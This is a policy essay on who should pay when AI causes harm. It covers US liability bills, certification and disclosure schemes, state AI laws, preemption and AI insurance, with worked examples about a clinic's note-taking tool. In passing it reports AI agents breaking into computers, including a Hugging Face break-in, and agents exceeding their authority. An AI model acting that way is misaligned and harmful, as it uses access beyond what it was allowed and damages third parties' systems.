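Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, responds to the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced it around the start of October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

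Under the present law, prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, wouldn't use that law to bring charges over these incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in AI and privacy, disagrees. He argues that only the first company whose agent hacked someone could say it didn't know this might happen. But a company can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that its own agent is breaking into a particular computer, so Kajunju's argument supports a finding of recklessness or negligence better than a finding of knowledge.

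*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a new bill that would set separate liability tests for an AI agent's operator and its developer. The operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and Murphy says executives might go to prison.

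The test for developers would depend almost entirely on their safeguards, because any company that trains a leading model should know the model can hack. This is sensible for hosted models, but for downloadable models, courts would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable. The bill would also change civil claims considerably, since current law lets some victims of hacking sue but excludes claims over negligently designed software.

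The operator's test is too lenient. Suppose a company saves $5,000 a year by giving its agent unrestricted internet access, which adds a 1% chance that the agent will do $1 million of damage to someone else's computers. The company should restrict the agent, because that would prevent $10,000 of expected harm. But the bill gives it no reason to restrict the agent if it doesn't know that the agent will hack anyone. When Hawley announced his plan, he proposed making users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A recklessness test would at least cover a company that had ignored clear warnings.

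At Hawley's hearing on these incidents, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, recommended strict liability for AI developers. That would work well for incidents during a developer's own tests. But when a customer runs the agent, holding only the developer strictly liable would give the customer too little reason to limit what the agent can access.

A week later, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of another bill, the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Those third parties would include the patient.

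### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The RISE Act, by contrast, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve their clients. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, introduced it in June 2025.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which summarizes a model's capabilities and test results, and a specification of how it intends the model to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding an important new failure. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate would also preserve state-law claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

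The best argument for the bill is that a clinic with good information can choose a safer product. If the software firm has 100 clinics as customers, its $30,000 check would cost $300 per clinic and save each an average of $700 in damages, so clinics that understood the risk would pay for the check. Disclosure could provide the information that Coase's argument requires.

But each clinic would have to read the documents, work out what a particular error rate means for its own patients, and confirm that the check was running. The provider's fix would be even harder to sell. Once the check is in place, the fix costs $200 per clinic and saves $250, and a net gain of $50 hardly justifies an hour of a doctor's time. If clinics ignored the disclosures and both firms were immune, neither firm would have a legal reason to take its precaution, and the total cost could rise to $100,000 a year.

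Another drawback of disclosing only known failures is that a developer that tests less has less to disclose. The bill would be better if it required standard tests for each professional use, such as counting the wrong doses in 10,000 notes.

The American Medical Association has proposed protecting doctors who use AI as intended. If Congress passed both that protection and the RISE Act without assigning the loss to anyone else, an injured patient might be unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer. The association also wants vendors to carry insurance and take more responsibility, which the RISE Act would largely prevent.

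### Immunity in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more demanding exchange. Under this voluntary system, private bodies authorized and overseen by the government would certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil claims such as negligence) when users misuse their models.

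Ball would certify companies rather than individual models, partly because companies update their models often. Certifiers could examine internal testing, security and business practices. They could catch carelessness that a court would struggle to detect years later, and require tests that a company might otherwise avoid for fear of lawsuits.

This hypothetical example shows when a voluntary scheme improves safety. Misuse of a provider's model causes $10 million of harm a year. A $1 million filter would prevent $4 million of that harm, and $2 million of safety training would prevent another $4 million. The scheme's certificate requires both. The provider joins only if the certificate costs it less than staying out and paying damages.

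| Share of the harm that victims recover | Cheapest choice without a certificate | Provider's cost without a certificate | Joins for $3 million? | Total cost to society, without the scheme and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No precautions | $2 million | No | $10 million, $10 million |
| 40% | Filter only | $3.4 million | Yes | $7 million, $5 million |
| 100% | Both | $5 million | Yes | $5 million, $5 million |

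If victims rarely win, immunity is worth too little to persuade the provider to accept a strict standard. The provider in the first row would accept a certificate that required only the filter, which would reduce the total cost to $7 million. If victims always recover their losses, the provider already takes both precautions, so the certificate adds no safety and deprives victims of $2 million in compensation. The scheme helps most when victims' chances of recovery fall between these extremes. Because it depends on a credible threat of liability, a law that makes misuse claims easier could let certifiers set a stricter standard. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a policy report on AI agents, similarly recommends investigating how to combine different approaches to liability.

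The standard has to keep improving, because a certified provider gains little from precautions that its certificate doesn't require. Competition between certifiers might produce better tests. But it would also tempt companies to choose the most lenient certifier, much as banks could seek out favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and certifiers would need their own incentive to refuse a large customer.

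Certification could also move losses to deploying businesses. If a clinic's receptionist used the note-taking product to run a scam, the victim couldn't sue the certified provider and might sue the software firm instead. The firm can limit what users type, so holding it partly liable makes sense, but it can't retrain the model to recognize scams. A certificate should therefore require the provider to share warnings and monitoring tools with its customers.

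Ball's protection covers only misuse, so it wouldn't affect a claim over a wrong dose in normal use. It also wouldn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, because no outside user was misusing the model. Ball's protection is therefore much less risky for victims than the RISE Act, which protects developers when professionals use their products as intended.

A weaker form of protection may be better than immunity. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could consider whether a product complied with safety rules, but compliance wouldn't automatically defeat a claim. Companies would still benefit from following a good standard, and victims could recover if the standard didn't cover an obvious danger. Companies would have less certainty than under immunity, but they would keep some incentive to exceed the minimum.

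### State laws

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a defence like Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for itself, but leaves other defences in place. In the clinic case, the provider could still argue that the software firm's prompt caused the mistake, and the firm could still blame the doctor.

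California's AB 316 prevents both providers and deployers from arguing that the AI itself was to blame, but it doesn't divide the loss between them. It may also achieve less than it appears to, since a developer can still argue that its agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. Courts should require evidence for that argument, such as thorough tests that failed to reveal the behaviour. Otherwise developers could use it to make much the same defence that the law bans.

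Colorado has gone further in assigning duties. Its 2024 AI Act would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare.

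Developers will have to explain their tool's intended uses and limitations to deployers. Deployers will have to tell people about their use of the tool, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. This division is sensible because the developer knows the tool and the deployer deals with the person. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

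Victims can still sue under existing discrimination laws. Each company's fault then depends on what it contributed, and a contract can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so the company that could have prevented the discrimination still has a reason to do so. But the law probably wouldn't cover the clinic's notes, since drafting a note doesn't decide whether a patient receives care.

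Texas has already enacted a form of safe harbour. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, unlawfully discriminating or causing certain other harms. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing, which gives companies a good reason to test. It also has a defence if somebody else misused its system. This defence is less useful, because it may excuse a developer that could have prevented the misuse cheaply. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so neither defence protects the provider from the patient's negligence claim.

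A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would allow joint and several liability among the companies in the supply chain. But a developer would no longer count as the manufacturer if a third party had substantially altered the model. That exception should apply only if the alteration caused the harm. Otherwise, a firm that retrained a model to write shorter notes might free the provider from liability for a flaw that predated the retraining.

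### The administration's turn to existing law

President Donald Trump's administration has resisted new safety rules and increasingly relies on the threat of liability instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control.

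On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so. In September, AI executives had signed a White House commitment to certain safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". A moral commitment doesn't give an injured person a legal claim, although a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

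Relying on existing law has some advantages. Congress doesn't have to predict how AI will develop, and courts can judge each accident using evidence of what happened. Ohm argues that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its powers against unfair and deceptive business practices.

Legal experts doubt that this is enough. Eastland reports that there are few precedents on who should pay for damage by AI agents or how careful their developers must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that the law hasn't settled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. The threat of a lawsuit may still make both companies more cautious, but each can hope that a court will blame the other. Standard contracts make this worse by letting the provider pass much of the cost to its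 customer.

Most injury claims arise under state law, which complicates the Trump administration's campaign against state AI rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a state law that clarifies liability, such as California's AB 316, could make the administration's own approach work better.

### A federal duty of care and the override of state law

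Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws.

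The "duty of care" that senators are considering for AI developers may differ from the duty in a negligence case. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Developers would owe that duty to a regulator, and it wouldn't necessarily let a victim sue. The proposal also concerns catastrophic risks, which don't include a wrong dose for one patient.

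The bill's effect on the clinic case would therefore depend on which state laws it overrode. If it removed only state rules on testing for catastrophic risks, the patient could still sue for negligence. If it also removed negligence claims against developers, the provider would lose its legal reason to make the fix. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked an injured patient's claims under state common law. A bill meant to preserve such claims should exempt them explicitly.

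Other drafts take different positions on state law.

| Draft | New federal duties | State laws it would override | Could the patient still sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits for large developers | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Yes |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, September 2026 | Care to prevent catastrophic risks | State AI laws, with details unsettled | Unclear |
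| Trump America AI Act, March 2026 | Care by developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm | Certain AI rules | Probably |

Trahan released the first of these with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the preemption had already drawn significant opposition. But Hujber explains that the draft would leave in place common-law remedies, general laws and state rules on the use or deployment of AI. The patient would still have a claim, and the provider would still have a reason to make its fix. The draft's duties fall mainly on developers of the most advanced models, so McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that they wouldn't apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations.

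The draft also defines "independent verification organizations", which resemble Ball's private certifiers (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary*). However, large developers would have to submit to outside audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Mandatory audits avoid the problem in the example above, where the provider refuses a strict certificate because victims rarely win.

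The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers. That suits the wrong-dose case better than a duty on one party alone. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that the draft would override certain state AI rules but let states offer greater protection, which may leave much of state law intact despite the draft's stated aim of creating a single national rulebook.

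A national rule makes the most sense for training models, because a provider normally trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build 50 versions. It makes less sense for injury claims. Car makers also sell the same cars nationwide, and they manage with negligence and product liability laws that vary by state. If a provider makes its model copy doses accurately, it reduces its liability in every state.

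By late September, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

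## Firms that cannot pay, and insurance

A new federal law could make the software firm liable for every wrong dose, but it couldn't make the firm pay more than it owns. A company is "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company takes too little care and does too much of the activity that creates the risk.

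In the earlier example where the software firm alone was liable and had only $1 million, running its check would have raised its expected cost from $20,000 to $36,000 a year, so the firm did best to skip it.

The firm also keeps selling a product that would lose money if the firm had to pay for all the harm. Because the firm has only $1 million to lose, it keeps $30,000 of the $50,000 that the product earns each year.

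Shavell found that a negligence rule works better than strict liability for this problem. The next table shows the firm's expected yearly cost, assuming a court would consider the firm careful if it ran the check.

| Firm's assets | Without the check | With the check, strict liability | With the check, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $36,000 | $30,000 |
| $1.8 million | $36,000 | $40,800 | $30,000 |
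| $3 million | $60,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 |

The firm needs about $2.1 million in assets before the check is worth buying under strict liability, but only $1.5 million under negligence, where the check frees it from all liability. A firm can also choose to have few assets, for example by putting its riskiest product in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

### When the provider pays the rest

Under Hay and Spier's rule, the provider would pay the $4 million that the software firm can't. The provider would then make its fix, but the firm would still skip the check, so the total cost would fall only to $70,000. The EU's joint and several liability has a similar effect if the model was defective.

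Some harms are too large for even the provider to pay for. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that criminals use a model to do $200 billion of damage, and the provider could pay only $20 billion. A $50 million precaution would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year. But it would reduce the provider's expected liability by only $10 million a year, so the provider would not take it, and there is no richer company up the supply chain to pay the rest.

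Insurance covers little of this gap. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) says that a company takes even less care if it expects the government to rescue it. Shavell's alternatives for such cases include safety regulation and criminal penalties, which can influence a company no matter how little it could pay in damages.

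### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

A firm with $1 million has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $5 million of cover would be $30,000 a year with the check in place, and four fifths of that would go towards damages the firm could not pay itself. Shavell proves that below a certain level of assets, even a firm that dislikes risk buys no cover. A hospital group can require its suppliers to carry insurance, but a single clinic may not think to ask.

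If the firm must buy insurance, the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can confirm that the check is running. If it can, it would charge $100,000 without the check and $30,000 with it. The firm would save $70,000 on its premium by spending $30,000 on the check, so it would run the check.

An insurer might also be able to check whether the provider has made its fix, which the software firm can't do. The insurer could run one good test of how often a model garbles doses and use the result for every policyholder that uses the model. If it then charged a premium of $5,000 instead of $30,000 for using a model with the fix, the software firm would pay up to $25,000 more for that model, and the provider would have a reason to make the fix.

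Insurance makes things worse if the insurer can't tell whether the firm runs the check. A firm with $3 million and no insurance runs the check. If the law made it buy full coverage at a premium that didn't depend on the check, the firm would save $30,000 by skipping the check, and the total cost would rise from $60,000 to $100,000.

Trout lists several ways insurers can limit this loss of care, known as moral hazard: deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring, and refusing to pay customers who broke the policy's conditions. Insurers sometimes also improve safety for everyone. Allen notes that American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. But Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information.

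Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, but his conclusions are fairly cautious. He finds that insurance can improve safety most in catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less in ordinary product accidents, where customers already put pressure on sellers. The wrong-dose case falls between these two, because the clinic chooses the product but the patient gets hurt.

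### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses from AI because they didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the early days of hacking, when insurers found they were covering losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and then sold separate cyber policies.

The same process began for AI in January 2026, when Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to Verisk's description in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal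 and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products.

Under the first or third exclusion, the software firm's general policy would not cover the wrong dose. The firm might also have a policy for professional mistakes, but those often exclude bodily injury. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. If the model writes the wrong dose and a nurse then ignores a warning on the drug's packaging, an insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed even broader wording, which Allen quotes as covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the clinic could lose its cover if a patient wrongly blamed the software for a doctor's own mistake.

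It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed by April to use the standard forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. But a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so these figures don't support the article's headline. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

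Because of this uncertainty, a firm may wrongly believe it is insured, take less care, and then be unable to pay when someone gets hurt.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover some businesses at all. This argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements, since the bakery keeps the rest of its cover, but it applies less well to a firm whose only product is AI.

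### Specialist cover and its conditions

Some insurers now sell the missing cover separately. Allen's examples include CFC, which added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June, and Munich Re, which evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and now insures its performance. Limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would easily pay for the patient's injury but is far too little for a model provider.

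In November the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the policy can cover agents that exceed their authority, inaccurate or unsafe output, and claims for bodily injury from relying on that output. Cowbell considers how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls apply. These are good criteria because the customer can change them. A clinic that lets its appointment agent cancel scans without approval should pay more than one that reviews cancellations.

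Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning state regulators haven't approved its terms. State funds that pay claims when an insurer fails usually don't cover such policies, so the patient also depends on the insurer staying solvent. In August, Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reported that no admitted product replaced the cover that the new exclusions remove.

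The start-up Harbor plans to go further by monitoring all of a company's agents, blocking bad actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can block harmful actions faces much less risk from careless customers. But Harbor has just raised $10 million, which would pay for only two injuries like the patient's unless larger insurers backed it.

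The conditions of specialist cover can also leave careful customers uninsured. Insurers increasingly ask for records of bias tests and rules for human review. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns in Zorz's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that an insurer may treat a customer's answers as binding promises and use them to deny a claim. If the software firm states that a doctor reads every note, one doctor's lapse could leave the firm without cover. A fairer condition would require something the firm controls, such as designing the product to save a dose only after a doctor confirms it.

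### When one model fails for thousands of customers

Insurers can normally predict their total losses because accidents at different customers are mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the software firm, each with a 0.6% yearly chance of causing a $5 million injury. On average it pays for six injuries a year, or $30 million. If the injuries are independent, its losses would exceed $75 million in only about one year in 2,000.

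Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only risk is a 0.6% chance that a faulty update causes an injury at every one of them. The average loss is still $30 million a year, but the insurer needs $5 billion available to cover all the injuries at once. If investors want an 8% return on that money, each firm's premium rises from about $36,000 to $430,000. Real risks are less extreme, but the example shows why an insurer may exclude a risk rather than charge more to cover it. Allen concludes that no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of one fault causing losses at many firms at once.

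An insurer that covers customers of several model providers reduces its risk less than it might expect. In their research, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even among businesses that use different providers, according to Rosanes's *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (2026). *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) attributes this to hidden weaknesses that the systems share. This is plausible, since providers train on much of the same text and many rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

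The provider is best placed to prevent such a failure, for example by testing each update before releasing it. An insurer that has paid a claim can normally take over its customer's right to sue the provider, but the provider's liability cap applies to the insurer too. In the extreme example, with a cap of $300,000 per firm, the insurer could recover at most $300 million of the $5 billion it paid. So the cap weakens the provider's incentive to prevent failures and makes its customers harder to insure.

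Allen proposes that the federal government share the largest losses, as it has done for terrorism since the attacks of 2001. This would probably persuade more insurers to sell cover. But AI companies can do much more to prevent model failures than property owners can to prevent terrorism, so the government should recover its share from careless providers.

### Three remedies compared

The next table shows three remedies applied to the software firm with $1 million. The provider is not liable to the patient except where noted.

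| Remedy | Firm's check | Provider's fix | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | $100,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can see the check | Yes | No | $60,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can't see it | No | No | $100,000 |
| Provider pays whatever the firm can't | No | Yes | $70,000 |
| Compensation fund with an equal levy on every firm | No | No | $100,000 |

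All three remedies pay the patient in full, but they differ greatly in how much harm they prevent.

The main objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers may be unable to observe how much care a firm takes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that in this case it may be better to require firms to have a minimum level of assets. But that rule excludes small firms whose products are worth selling. Compulsory insurance is less restrictive, because a firm with a good product can borrow to pay the premium. Still, if every insurer excludes medical AI, requiring firms to insure it amounts to a ban.

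Making the provider pay works well only if the provider can control what the firm does. If the provider hosts its model, it can make the check a condition of access. Its fix would then cost $20,000 and save it the same amount, so even a small concern for its reputation would lead it to make the fix, and the total would fall to $55,000. A provider whose model anyone can download cannot make the firm do the check, so the firm would continue to skip it.

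A compensation fund does the least for safety. If 1,000 firms shared the cost of all the unpaid damages equally, a firm that started running the check would save the fund $56,000 a year but lower its own levy by only $56. A fund is still useful as a last resort for victims who can't find a solvent defendant. New York and New Jersey have used such funds to compensate people injured by uninsured drivers, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests drawing on American vaccine law in a similar way.

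For catastrophes, Trout would require a few leading developers to buy insurance, ideally from a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned. Members of a mutual pay for each other's disasters, so each has a reason to demand care from the others. The mutual probably couldn't pay for $200 billion of damage either, so most of its value would come from inspecting its members before anything went wrong.
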